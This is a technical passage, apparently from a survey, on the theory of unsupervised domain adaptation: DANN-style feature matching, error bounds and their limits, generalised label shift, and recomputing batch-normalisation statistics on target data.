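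Several groups have looked for the same effect in trained networks. In *Transferability vs. Discriminability*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) analysed the spectrum of the features and found that adversarial training made them more transferable but worse at separating the classes. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an earlier measurement in which the best joint error was much higher on DANN's features than on those of a pre-trained ResNet-50. *Interventional Domain Adaptation* (2020) also found that DANN increased the joint error.

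A higher joint error doesn't necessarily lower target accuracy. DANN still beat the source-only model on Office-31, so the reduction in divergence can outweigh the increase in joint error. It is unclear how large that increase usually is. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) acknowledges this and assumes that the joint error stays small.

### An upper bound with the labelling functions in it

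Zhao and colleagues replace $\lambda^*$ with a term that describes the mismatch more directly. Let $\eta_s(x)=p_s(y=1|x)$ and $\eta_t(x)=p_t(y=1|x)$ be the *labelling functions* of the two domains. Their bound is

$$R_t(h) \;\le\; R_s(h) \;+\; d_{\tilde{\mathcal{H}}}(p_s,p_t) \;+\; \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{p_s}|\eta_s-\eta_t|,\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}|\eta_s-\eta_t|\big\},$$

where $d_{\tilde{\mathcal{H}}}$ is a close relative of the divergence above. If the input determines the label, $\mathbb{E}_{p_s}|\eta_s-\eta_t|$ is the share of source examples that the target's labelling function would label differently. This share is 1 for the mismatched features in the table and 0 for the reflected ones. Under covariate shift it is always 0, and then a low source error and a small divergence are enough for a low target error. In feature matching, however, covariate shift has to hold for the features.

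The labelling-function term predates the paper by Zhao and colleagues. It appears in a 2007 bound by Ben-David and others, which Redko and colleagues list. That bound also contains a distance between distributions that cannot in general be estimated from finite samples, whereas the distance Zhao and colleagues use can be.

They state their theorem for any set $\mathcal{H}$, but the proof assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ contains the labelling functions. The theorem holds if it does, but can fail otherwise. Suppose that $\mathcal{H}$ contains only the rules "everyone is healthy" and "everyone is ill", that covariate shift holds, and that 10% of source patients and 90% of target patients are ill. The two rules disagree about every patient in both domains, so the divergence is zero. The theorem would then cap the target error of "everyone is healthy" at its source error of 10%, but its actual target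 error is 90%. For real images, $\mathcal{H}$ must be rich to contain the labelling functions, and a richer $\mathcal{H}$ can only increase the divergence.

Zhao and colleagues also claim that their bound is tighter than the older one in some cases. In their example, their term is $\tfrac12$ and they say $\lambda^*$ is 1. But $\lambda^*$ is at most $\tfrac12$ there, because the set of rules they choose includes one that labels all of the source and half of the target correctly.

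### When the class proportions differ

The counterexample shows that matching can fail, but Zhao and colleagues prove that perfect matching must cause errors when the class proportions differ between source and target, whichever features the network learns. They measure the difference between two distributions with the Jensen-Shannon distance $d_{\mathrm{JS}}$, which is the square root of the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of each distribution from their midpoint. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Below, $Y$ denotes the true labels, $\hat Y$ the predicted labels and $Z$ the features.

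1. The classifier computes its predictions from the features alone, so the predictions cannot differ between domains by more than the features do: $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(\hat Y_s,\hat Y_t)\le d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_s,Z_t)$.
2. A classifier with error $R$ predicts class 1 at a rate within $R$ of the true rate. For two classes, this implies $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y,\hat Y)\le\sqrt{R}$ within each domain.
3. The distance obeys the triangle inequality. Going from the true source labels to the predicted source labels, then to the predicted target labels, then to the true target labels gives
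$$d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_s,Y_t)\le\sqrt{R_s}+d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_s,Z_t)+\sqrt{R_t}.$$
4. For any two non-negative numbers, $(\sqrt a+\sqrt b)^2\le 2(a+b)$. So if the labels differ at least as much as the features do,

$$R_s+R_t\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Y_s,Y_t)-d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_s,Z_t)\big)^2.$$

Suppose half the source patients and 90% of the target patients are ill. The squared Jensen-Shannon distance between the two label distributions is then 0.147. If the features match perfectly, $d_{\mathrm{JS}}(Z_s,Z_t)=0$, and the source and target errors must sum to at least half of 0.147, or about 0.07.

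Counting predictions gives a stronger result. Half of the source patients are ill, compared with 90% of the target patients. If the features have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier predicts "ill" at the same rate $q$ in both. Its error is at least $|0.5-q|$ on the source and $|0.9-q|$ on the target, so the two errors sum to at least 0.4 for any $q$. A classifier that makes no errors on the source therefore calls 50 of every 100 target patients ill and misses at least 40 of the 90 who are.

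Matching causes all of the loss. If the outbreak changed only the proportion of ill patients, as label shift assumes, a source-only model that made no errors on the source would also make none on the target. Its features would differ between domains because ill patients are more common in the target, and matching removes this difference.

The counting argument also covers imperfect matching and more than two classes. Let $\mathrm{TV}$ be the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. Then

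$$R_s+R_t\;\ge\;\mathrm{TV}(Y_s,Y_t)-\mathrm{TV}(Z_s,Z_t).$$

With perfectly matched features, this is always at least twice the Jensen-Shannon bound. Using separate feature extractors for source and target, as some methods do, does not help. Zhao and colleagues prove this for their bound, and the same holds for the counting argument because it depends only on the feature distributions.

Zhao and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they write that, with very different class proportions, minimising the source error and the feature distance "will only increase the target error". A lower bound on the sum of the source and target errors does not imply that either one rises. If a source-only model is wrong on 60% of target patients because of a new scanner, matching could still reduce that to 40%. Matching can also fail when the lower bound is zero. In the counterexample, the class proportions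 are equal and both lower bounds are zero, yet the errors sum to 1.

### The digit experiments

To test the theory, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on pairs of the digit-image datasets MNIST, SVHN and USPS (handwritten digits from American mail). The proportions of the ten digits differ among the three datasets. In all four adaptation tasks, target accuracy rose within ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising.

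They then made the proportions more unequal. With USPS as the target, they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST. If all ten digits were originally equally common in both sets, this would leave 0 to 4 at 23% of the source and 50% of the target, and with perfectly matched features the source and target errors would have to sum to at least 27%. In a second test, they kept only zeros and ones in both sets and removed 70% of the MNIST zeros. Averaged over five runs, target accuracy again rose and then fell, and the fall was larger than in the first experiments.

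This fits the theory, but other explanations are possible. Zhao and colleagues report no comparison in which the class proportions are equal, and they used more powerful networks in the unbalanced tests, so the proportions were not the only difference. Networks can also lose target accuracy late in training without any matching, as Ganin and colleagues found on the Office pairs. A cleaner test would train the same network on the same images, with and without the discriminator, and vary only the class proportions.

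### What the upper bounds guarantee in practice

An upper bound on an error rate is *vacuous* if it is 100% or more, since no classifier can do worse than that. Burns and Steinhardt, in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, argue that the bounds behind feature matching are probably vacuous in practice. Most methods ignore $\lambda^*$, which could be large. One can make it small by choosing a very flexible $\mathcal{H}$, but this creates another problem. If $\lambda^*=0$, then $h^*$ makes no errors, and disagreeing with it is the same as being wrong. The bound becomes

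$$R_t(h)\;\le\;R_s(h)+\max_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|R_t(h')-R_s(h')\big|,$$

which is true of any two domains, because it only says that the target error exceeds the source error by no more than the largest gap there is. A flexible set of networks is likely to include one that does well on the source and badly on the target, so the largest gap will be close to 1.

This argument is strongest for raw inputs. If the features match perfectly, the divergence is zero even for a very flexible $\mathcal{H}$, and if $\lambda^*$ were also zero *for those features*, the target error could not exceed the source error. That guarantee would require knowing $\lambda^*$. Burns and Steinhardt similarly object that the bound of Zhao and colleagues contains a quantity that no one can observe and that matching methods ignore, with no explanation of why it should be small.

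Sampling error alone can also make the bound vacuous. In the version that Redko and colleagues give, the omitted term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2m)+\ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $m$ is the number of unlabelled examples from each domain, $1-\delta$ is the probability with which the bound holds, and $V$ is the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$, the largest number of points that its classifiers can label in every possible way. For a neural network with a million weights, $V$ can easily exceed a million. With $V$ at one million and 60,000 images per domain, the term is about 79, or 7,900%. A single linear layer on 256 features has a VC dimension of only 257, but the term is still about 1.27, even if the features were fixed before anyone collected the data.

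Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds on target error for adaptation without target labels. Twenty-two contain a term that cannot be estimated without those labels, even under covariate shift with overlapping support, and none of the original papers had computed its bound in full. Breitholtz and Johansson then computed four bounds on two binary classification tasks. One task mixed MNIST and MNIST-M in different proportions, and the other mixed chest X-rays from two collections. They designed both tasks to satisfy covariate shift and overlap, yet all four bounds were above 100%.

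Breitholtz and Johansson improved the bounds by splitting the source data. A network first trains on one part for one epoch, then continues on all of it, and the bound depends on how far the network's weights move in the second stage instead of on the network's size. This brought some of the bounds below 100%. The tightest one needs target labels. The best of those that don't uses importance weighting, and they assumed that the importance weights were known exactly. The result applies to a network drawn at random around the trained weights, not to the trained network itself.

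So a meaningful guarantee is possible for neural networks, but this one does not cover feature matching. One of the four bounds used MMD between the raw inputs, and the MMD term dominated that bound at first. Measuring MMD between learned features could reduce that term but would add an unobservable error, and Breitholtz and Johansson did not pursue this approach.

### Why matching often works anyway

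An upper bound above 100% on target error doesn't mean that matching will fail, because the actual error could still be anything, including zero. Matching raised average accuracy on both Office benchmarks. Burns and Steinhardt accept that many alignment methods are effective in practice, but object that the theory doesn't explain why.

The lower bounds on error are above zero only when class proportions differ between source and target, and they grow in proportion to the difference. If half the source patients and 55% of the target patients are ill, then under perfect matching the source and target error rates add up to at least five percentage points. That would be small next to DANN's gain of about 24 points on MNIST-M. Real networks also match features imperfectly, which lowers the bound. In the example with 50% and 90% ill, it falls to zero once the total variation distance between the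 source and target features reaches 0.4.

Labels can be swapped even when class proportions are equal. In the counterexample, the wrong extractor and the reflected one have the same source error and the same divergence, so the training objective has the same value for both. Which one a network learns depends on its starting weights and on what kinds of function it learns easily. The source values nearest the target lie just below 0, the target values nearest the source lie just above 1, and both have label 1. The reflection gives them nearly the same feature, while the wrong extractor maps them to opposite ends of the interval. A network that tends to give similar inputs similar features is therefore more likely to learn the reflection. Neither upper bound accounts for this tendency, and a guarantee for feature matching has to assume something about the shift or the extractor that makes the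 right match likely.

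## Conditions under which feature matching is proved to work

Covariate shift is not enough to serve as that extra assumption. Even if it holds and the source and target inputs have nearly the same distribution, a low source error does not guarantee a low target error. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* for every algorithm that learns from labelled source data and unlabelled target data, including feature matching.

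### Two pairs of assumptions that do not suffice

Suppose 1,000 source points and 1,000 target points alternate along a line. The source labels are all 0, and the target labels are either all 1 or all 0. Covariate shift holds in both cases because no point occurs in both domains, so none has conflicting labels. Let $\mathcal{H}$ contain only thresholds, which predict 1 below a cut-off and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only between their cut-offs, and the numbers of source and target points in any interval differ by at most one, so the divergence is only 0.002.

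The learner receives the same data in both cases. Any classifier is wrong in one case at exactly the target points where it is right in the other, so its two target errors sum to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. Covariate shift and a small divergence are therefore not enough to guarantee a low target error.

Covariate shift and a small best joint error $\lambda^*$ are not enough either. Suppose the source is spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.97 and 0.99 and label 1 elsewhere. The whole target lies between 0.99 and 1, where its points again alternate with source points. If the target labels are all 1, the rule "always 1" is wrong on 2% of the source and none of the target. If they are all 0, the rule "1 below 0.97 and 0 above" is wrong on 1% of the source and none of the target. The best joint error is at most 2% in both cases, but the learner can't tell which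 rule to use.

The Ben-David bound shows that a small divergence and a small $\lambda^*$ together suffice. But under those conditions a classifier trained only on the source already has a low target error, so neither the covariate shift assumption nor adaptation is needed.

The source and target share no points in these constructions. Ben-David and colleagues argue that giving the target's points a tiny source probability would create overlap without changing anything important, since a finite source sample would rarely include those points. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner found that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs grows without limit with the size of the domain. They also describe settings in which unlabelled target data are provably useful because they can supply most of those examples.

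Importance weighting has a similar problem. Take the second construction without the alternating points, so that the source also covers the target region and has label 1 there. Unweighted training picks "1 below 0.97", the threshold with the lowest source error, and weighted training picks "always 1". If the target labels are 1, the unweighted classifier gets them all wrong and the weighted one gets them all right. If the target labels are 0, the results are reversed. Labels of 0 would violate covariate shift, so this case doesn't undermine the derivation of importance weighting, but the training data are the same in both cases.

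### Why the upper bound under covariate shift still holds

The upper bound of Zhao and colleagues seems to contradict this. In the example with alternating points, the classifier "always 0" makes no source errors, the divergence is tiny, and covariate shift removes the labelling term. The bound would therefore put the target error at no more than 0.1%, but the actual error is 100% if the target labels are all 1.

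As the previous section showed, the bound can fail if $\mathcal{H}$ doesn't contain the labelling function. In that example, the labelling function equals 1 at every target point and 0 at every source point, and no threshold can reproduce it. If we add it to $\mathcal{H}$, the divergence rises to its maximum, because the function disagrees with "always 0" at every target point and no source point. The bound then becomes 100%, which removes the contradiction.

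If the input determines the label and the labelling function is in $\mathcal{H}$, covariate shift also implies $\lambda^*=0$, because that function is correct in both domains. The two results therefore agree. For a network whose final layer is linear, the condition is demanding, because a single linear rule on the features must give the correct labels in both domains. Source labels can confirm this only for the source domain.

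### Covariate shift can hold for the inputs and fail for the features

Suppose an extractor gives two kinds of patient the same feature $z$. Patients of the first kind have a 10% chance of being ill, and those of the second kind 50%, in both domains. In the source, three quarters of the patients with feature $z$ are of the first kind, so 20% of them are ill. In the target only one quarter are, so 40% are ill. Nothing has changed for either kind of patient, but $p(y|z)$ has doubled. In general,

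$$p_t(y|z)=\sum_{x:\,f(x)=z} p(y|x)\,p_t(x|z),$$

and the source has the same formula with $p_s(x|z)$ as the weights.

Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, note that an invertible extractor avoids this problem because it never gives two inputs the same feature. A weaker condition is that all inputs with the same feature have the same $p(y|x)$, in which case the weights don't matter. Statisticians call such features *sufficient* because they keep all the information in the input about the label. Training on source labels favors features that predict the label in the source, but it does not encourage the network to keep information that is useful only in the target.

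Invertibility also conflicts with the purpose of matching. If product photographs and clip art have no images in common, an invertible extractor gives them no features in common either. Matching them requires giving some photograph and some drawing the same feature, but assuming covariate shift in the images doesn't guarantee that the two have the same label.

Johansson and colleagues give an example with two measurements, each between −1 and 1. The label is 1 if the second measurement is positive. The two measurements always have opposite signs in the source and the same sign in the target. Each measurement on its own has the same uniform distribution in both domains, so an extractor that keeps only one of them matches the two domains perfectly.

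| Measurement kept | Rule learned from the source | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1 if positive | 0% | 0% |
| First | 1 if negative | 0% | 100% |

Covariate shift holds for the inputs, and a matched feature predicts the label perfectly in both domains. Johansson and colleagues show that feature matching needs such a feature, but this example proves that its existence is not enough. The training objective has the same value in both rows.

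### Overlap instead of equal distributions

If $p(y|z)$ is the same in both domains, the two feature distributions don't have to be equal. It is enough that the source has data wherever the target does. Johansson and colleagues build a bound on this idea. With error rates as the loss, it is

$$R_t \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{p_s}\big[w(z)\,\ell\big] \;+\; d_{\mathrm{supp}} \;+\; \eta.$$

The first term is the source error with importance weights $w(z)=p_t(z)/p_s(z)$, except that the weight is 1 wherever the source density is below a chosen minimum. The second term, $d_{\mathrm{supp}}$, is the share of target examples minus the share of source examples in the regions where the source density is below that minimum and the target density is higher. The last term, $\eta$, is the change in target error caused by differences in $p(y|z)$ between the domains. Measuring it requires target labels, but it is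 zero for an invertible extractor.

In the earlier example, half the source patients and 90% of the target patients are ill, and the feature value is 1 for ill patients and −1 for healthy ones in both domains. The weights are 1.8 for ill patients and 0.2 for healthy ones, the source covers both feature values, and the bound is zero for a classifier with no source errors. Matching the features exactly would force a target error of at least 40%.

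Distances such as MMD can be smaller when the overlap condition fails than when it holds. Johansson and colleagues show this with two pairs of distributions. The source covers the target completely in the first pair ($d_{\mathrm{supp}}=0$) and leaves part of it uncovered in the second ($d_{\mathrm{supp}}=0.33$), yet the second pair has the smaller MMD.

They then tested DANN with MNIST as both source and target, removing one digit class after another from the target. The source covered the target throughout, so no adaptation was necessary, yet DANN's target error rose steadily as classes were removed. With MNIST-M as the target, DANN helped when few classes were missing, but as more were removed it eventually did no better than the source-only model.

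Overlap fails between MNIST and MNIST-M, since a colour image has probability zero under MNIST. Johansson and colleagues take DANN's success there as support for the claim that some matched representation predicts the labels. When they kept DANN's features and retrained only the classifier on target labels, it did almost as well as a network trained entirely on target labels, so the target classes were still separable in those features. This doesn't show that the joint error was low, because the retrained classifier could have been wrong on the source.

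### Relaxed alignment

*Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) turns a similar idea into a training objective. One way to write a relaxed requirement is

$$p_t(z)\;\le\;(1+\beta)\,p_s(z)\qquad\text{for every } z.$$

This condition rules out target features that are rare in the source but allows source features that are rare in the target. If $p(y|z)$ is also the same in both domains, then $R_t\le(1+\beta)R_s$, because no error can be more than $1+\beta$ times as common in the target as in the source.

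In the example where 50% of source patients and 90% of target patients are ill, the ill patients' feature is 1.8 times as common in the target, so $\beta=0.8$ is the smallest value that leaves the correct features unchanged. A source error of 2% then guarantees a target error of at most 3.6%. With $\beta=0.5$, a classifier that makes no source errors could classify at most 75% of target patients as ill, so at least 15% of all target patients would be ill but classified as healthy. Choosing $\beta$ therefore requires a limit on how much more common any class can be in the target than in the source.

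Exactly matched features satisfy the relaxed requirement for any $\beta\ge 0$, even if their classes are swapped, so the requirement alone doesn't rule out a swap. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* proves that relaxed alignment leads to good target performance under specific assumptions about the data distributions, and derives adversarial losses from it. The paper also reports better target accuracy on synthetic and real datasets, which supports the method but doesn't show that real data satisfy the assumptions.

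### Generalised label shift

Label shift fails for images from a new scanner, because ill lungs look different. It could still hold for features that capture only the shape of the lung. Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, call this assumption *generalised label shift*:

$$p_s(z|y)=p_t(z|y)\qquad\text{for every class } y.$$

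If each class has the same feature distribution in both domains, any classifier on these features also has the same error rate on each class in both. Suppose a classifier is wrong for 2% of healthy patients and 6% of ill ones. Its error is 4% on a source where half the patients are ill and 5.6% on a target where 90% are. Neither error can exceed 6%, whatever the class proportions. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the source and target errors sum to at most twice the highest error rate of any class in the source. Measuring that rate requires only source labels.

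The difficulty is to find features that satisfy the assumption. Matching $p_s(z)$ to $p_t(z)$ is the wrong objective if class proportions differ. Generalised label shift instead implies

$$p_t(z)=\sum_y w_y\,p_s(z,y),\qquad w_y=\frac{p_t(y)}{p_s(y)},$$

so the target features should match the source features after each source example gets the weight of its class.

Such a match does not by itself imply generalised label shift, because the classes could still be swapped. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that it does if the feature space splits into one region per class and every source and target example falls in the region of its own class. Matching the weighted features then also matches the classes. This clustering condition rules out swaps by assumption, and checking it in the target requires target labels. They also prove that generalised label shift holds if the weighted features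 match perfectly and the source and target errors are both zero.

The weights have to be estimated without target labels. Let $C_{ij}$ be the share of source examples with predicted class $i$ and true class $j$, and $\mu_i$ the share of target examples with predicted class $i$. Under generalised label shift, the vector of weights $w$ satisfies $Cw=\mu$, which determines $w$ if $C$ is invertible. Because inverting an estimated matrix is unstable, Tachet des Combes and colleagues instead choose the $w$ that comes closest to solving the equation, subject to the weights being non-negative and the target class proportions they imply summing to 1. They use these weights in IWDAN, their version of DANN.

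1. Start with a weight of 1 for every class.
2. Train for one epoch as in DANN, but multiply each source example's discriminator loss by its class weight. In the classification loss, give rare source classes more weight, so that every class counts equally.
3. Estimate $C$ and $\mu$ from the predictions made during the epoch, and solve for new weights.
4. Average the new weights with the old ones, and repeat from step 2.

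The estimate is only correct if generalised label shift already holds, but the training meant to achieve this uses the estimate, so wrong weights can persist. Suppose that, in the example with 50% and 90% ill, the network matches the features perfectly under equal weights and makes no source errors. It then predicts "ill" for half the target patients, and step 3 returns equal weights again instead of 1.8 and 0.2. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that any weights stay unchanged once the features match under them and the source error is zero, and acknowledge that these weights may not be the true ones. In their digit experiment, the estimates improved during training but didn't fully converge to the true values.

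The IWDAN paper regards the method's accuracy gains, which were larger with the true weights, as strong support for enforcing generalised label shift. A more direct test, possible on any benchmark with target labels, is to train a separate discriminator on the features of each class. If it can separate source from target within a class, the assumption fails for that network.

### Which invariance suits which causes

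Feature matching and generalised label shift keep different things constant across domains. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) ask which suits which problem. In one of their examples, a system screens photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at clinics in Thailand. Room lighting affects the photograph but doesn't cause the disease. It could still be associated with the disease, for example if staff more often leave the light on for patients with poor sight, and that habit could differ between clinics.

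Wang and Veitch assume that all causal relations are the same in every domain and that only non-causal associations between the label and the nuisance factor vary, because a hidden common cause of the two has a different distribution in each domain. They prove that only three families of causal structure fit these assumptions. For each family, they derive what stays constant across domains for features that the nuisance factor doesn't affect.

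| Causal structure | Example | What stays constant | Consequence for prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | Eye disease and a photograph of the retina | $p(z\|y)$ | The error changes only with the class proportions |
| The input doesn't depend on the label, and a hidden factor affects both the label and the nuisance factor | The text of a product review and whether a reader finds it helpful | $p(z)$ | No guarantee without further assumptions |
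| The input contains both causes and effects of the label | A disease and a large set of medical tests | $p(y\|z)$ | The same predictor is best in every domain |

DAN and DANN keep $p(z)$ constant across domains, which suits only the second structure. Even there, it doesn't guarantee accurate predictions, because a hidden factor can change how the label depends on the features after the network has removed all information about the nuisance factor. Wang and Veitch say that many benchmark tasks have the first structure, and they think this explains why methods that match features within classes did better in experiments by Tachet des Combes and colleagues.

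By the theorem, features that do not depend on the lighting have the listed property, but features with that property may still depend on the lighting. Enforcing the wrong property can increase this dependence. The theory also concerns training on several labelled domains, where one can measure $p(z|y)$ in each, whereas in adaptation the target has no labels. Wang and Veitch do not establish how often real shifts have the structure they assume.

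### Which assumptions unlabelled data can refute

Ben-David and colleagues wanted an assumption to meet three requirements: an expert in the application can judge whether it holds, it has a precise mathematical form, and it yields a guarantee. In 2010 they thought very few assumptions in use met all three. When experts can't judge whether an assumption holds, the unlabelled target data may at least show that it is false.

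Target inputs alone can never refute the claim that $p(y|x)$ or $p(y|z)$ is the same in both domains, because any set of them is compatible with it. Assumptions about the inputs within each class are easier to refute. In the marker example from the first section, where 80% of ill and 20% of healthy patients have the marker, label shift implies that between 20% and 80% of target patients have it. A rate of 90% in a large sample would rule out label shift.

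The same reasoning applies to generalised label shift, which requires the target features to be a mixture of the source's class distributions. If the source features are −1 for healthy patients and 1 for ill ones, target features of −2, 0 and 2 refute the assumption. Target features of −1 and 1 are compatible with it, even if the classes are swapped and the assumption is therefore false. This check applies only to one trained extractor, because an extractor that maps every input to the same point always satisfies generalised label shift.

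| Method | Sufficient assumption | Can unlabelled target data refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | Small divergence and small best joint error for the inputs, with a low source error | The small divergence, yes. The small joint error, no, unless every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$ already does badly on the source |
| Feature matching | $p(z)$ and $p(y\|z)$ are the same in both domains, with a low source error | Equal $p(z)$, yes. Equal $p(y\|z)$, no |
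| Importance weighting on features | The source covers the target's features, and $p(y\|z)$ is the same | Overlap, yes, if one states a minimum source density, though this is hard with many features. Equal $p(y\|z)$, no |
| Relaxed alignment | $p_t(z)\le(1+\beta)\,p_s(z)$, and $p(y\|z)$ is the same, with a low source error | The limit on $p_t(z)$, yes. Equal $p(y\|z)$, no |
| Class-weighted matching (IWDAN) | $p(z\|y)$ is the same in both domains, with a low error in every source class | In part: yes if no mixture of the source classes reproduces the target features, but swapped classes can go undetected |

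## Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics on target data

Recomputing batch-normalisation statistics requires only a trained network with batch-normalisation layers and some unlabelled target data. Unlike feature matching, it does not require the source data or a new training run. The procedure has four steps.

1. Freeze the learned weights, including the scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$ of each batch-normalisation layer.
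2. Pass unlabelled target data through the network.
3. In every batch-normalisation layer, replace each channel's source mean and variance with those of the target data.
4. Use the network on the target as before.

Changing one layer's statistics changes the inputs to all later layers, so each layer's statistics should be computed from data that have passed through the updated earlier layers. Standard software does this if only the batch-normalisation layers are switched to training mode, in which they normalise each batch by its own mean and variance. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, recommend this and advise users to shuffle the target data first. Otherwise a batch may contain images from a single class, and its statistics then describe that class instead of the target data as a whole. Training mode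 usually also overwrites the stored source statistics, so it is worth keeping a copy.

### The experiment that suggested the method

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Practical Domain Adaptation*, used a network trained on ImageNet, a set of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They also used two other image collections that shared the same classes, one from Caltech-256 and one from Bing image searches. They passed batches of 64 images through the network, each batch from a single collection, and recorded the mean and variance of every channel in a layer. A linear classifier given only these numbers identified almost perfectly which collection a batch came from.

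They hypothesised that a network's weights store what it has learned about the labels, while its batch-normalisation statistics store what is specific to the domain. If so, replacing the statistics would adapt the network to a new domain without losing knowledge about the classes. The experiment shows that the statistics differ between collections, but not that the weights are free of domain-specific knowledge or that the statistics contain no information about the classes.

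Li and colleagues called their method AdaBN, for "adaptive batch normalization". On Office-31 it raised average accuracy from 75.5% to 76.7%. It raised accuracy on three of the six source-target pairs, by up to 3.9 percentage points, and lowered it by up to half a point on the other three. The gains were much larger on the task of marking clouds in images from satellites with different sensors. The score was the overlap between predicted and true areas, divided by their combined area and averaged over classes. For a network trained on images from one satellite, AdaBN raised this score from 39% to 65% on images from a second satellite and from 15% to 30% on images from a third.

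### Whole target set, current batch or blend

AdaBN computes the statistics over the whole target set, which gives one fixed network for the target. *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (Nado, Padhy and colleagues, 2020) instead computes them from the batch being classified. This *prediction-time batch normalisation* suits systems that already process data in batches, because it needs no target data beforehand. The drawback is that the prediction for each image depends on the other images in its batch. Nado and colleagues found that storing the first batch's statistics and reusing them for all later batches with the same shift removed this dependence with little loss of performance.

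Updating only some of the layers is risky. When Nado and colleagues used target statistics in only the last batch-normalisation layer, the network did noticeably worse than with source statistics in every layer.

Schneider and colleagues take a weighted average of the source statistics and those of $n$ target images:

$$\bar\mu=\frac{N\mu_s+n\mu_t}{N+n},\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{N\sigma_s^2+n\sigma_t^2}{N+n}.$$

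The user chooses $N$, which acts like a number of imaginary source images added to the batch. With $N=0$ this is prediction-time batch normalisation, and as $N$ grows it approaches the source-only model. (The analogy is exact only for the mean. Pooling real images would also increase the variance by an amount that depends on the gap between $\mu_s$ and $\mu_t$.)

### One channel in numbers

The channel in the first section had a mean of 10, a standard deviation of 2, $\gamma=1.5$ and $\beta=0.5$, and it turned an input of 12 into an output of 2. Suppose a new scanner turns every activation $x$ into $0.5x+2$. The tissue that gave 12 now gives 8, and over all target images the channel has a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1.

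| Statistics | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1.5 × (8 − 10)/2 + 0.5 | −1 |
| Recomputed | 1.5 × (8 − 7)/1 + 0.5 | 2 |

Recomputing restores the original output exactly, and it does so for every input. If the shift turns $x$ into $ax+b$ with $a>0$, the mean becomes $a\mu+b$ and the standard deviation $a\sigma$, so that

$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu+b)}{a\sigma}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

$a$ and $b$ can differ between channels but must be the same for every target image. The target must also contain the same mix of patients as the source, since a different mix would change the mean and variance even if the scanner stayed the same.

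A small batch gives only a rough estimate of the target statistics. Suppose each image supplies one value and the values follow a normal distribution. The mean of $n$ values then has a standard error of $\sigma_t/\sqrt n$, which is 0.5 for a batch of four. If the batch mean is 7.5 instead of 7, the output for an input of 8 is 1.25 instead of 2. The variance estimate is also unreliable. For four values it averages 0.75 instead of 1, with a standard deviation of 0.61. With a single value the variance would be zero, and the output would be $\beta$ for every input. Convolutional layers avoid this extreme because each image supplies a value for every position in the feature map. But nearby positions tend to have similar values, so the 196 positions of a 14 by 14 map provide much less information than 196 independent values.

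Blending reduces this noise but pulls the estimate towards the source. For the mean, the expected squared error is

$$\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2},$$

where the first term in the numerator comes from the source mean being wrong for the target, and the second from the noise in the batch. The table gives the square root of this error, in target standard deviations, for the shift above and for a milder one that only adds 0.5 to each activation.

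| Shift | Source mean | 4 values | 4 values, $N=16$ | 100 values | 100 values, $N=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5x+2$ | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.40 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| $x+0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

Under the milder shift, a batch of four gives a worse estimate than the source mean, and the blend is better than either. Under the larger shift, blending makes the estimate worse. The error is smallest when $N=\sigma_t^2/(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, which is 16 for the milder shift and 1/9 for the larger one, so the best $N$ depends on the size of the shift, which is not known in advance. Schneider and colleagues derive bounds on the combined error in the mean and the standard deviation, which include the expression above. To choose $N$ in their experiments, they measured accuracy on four kinds of image corruption that they kept out of the test. Choosing $N$ this way requires labelled images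 with a similar shift.

### Gains on corrupted images

In 2020 several groups showed that recomputed statistics make networks much more robust to corrupted images. The main benchmark was ImageNet-C, which contains 50,000 ImageNet photographs altered by 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. The usual score is the mean corruption error (mCE). It divides a network's error on each kind of corruption by that of AlexNet and averages the results, so lower is better and values above 100% are possible. The ResNet-50 that Schneider and colleagues used had an mCE of 76.7% without adaptation. With blended statistics, they obtained these values:

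| Target images per batch, $n$ | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=64$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 62.2 | 63.2 |
| 128 | 62.8 | 62.5 | 62.0 | 61.6 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 62.1 | 61.9 |

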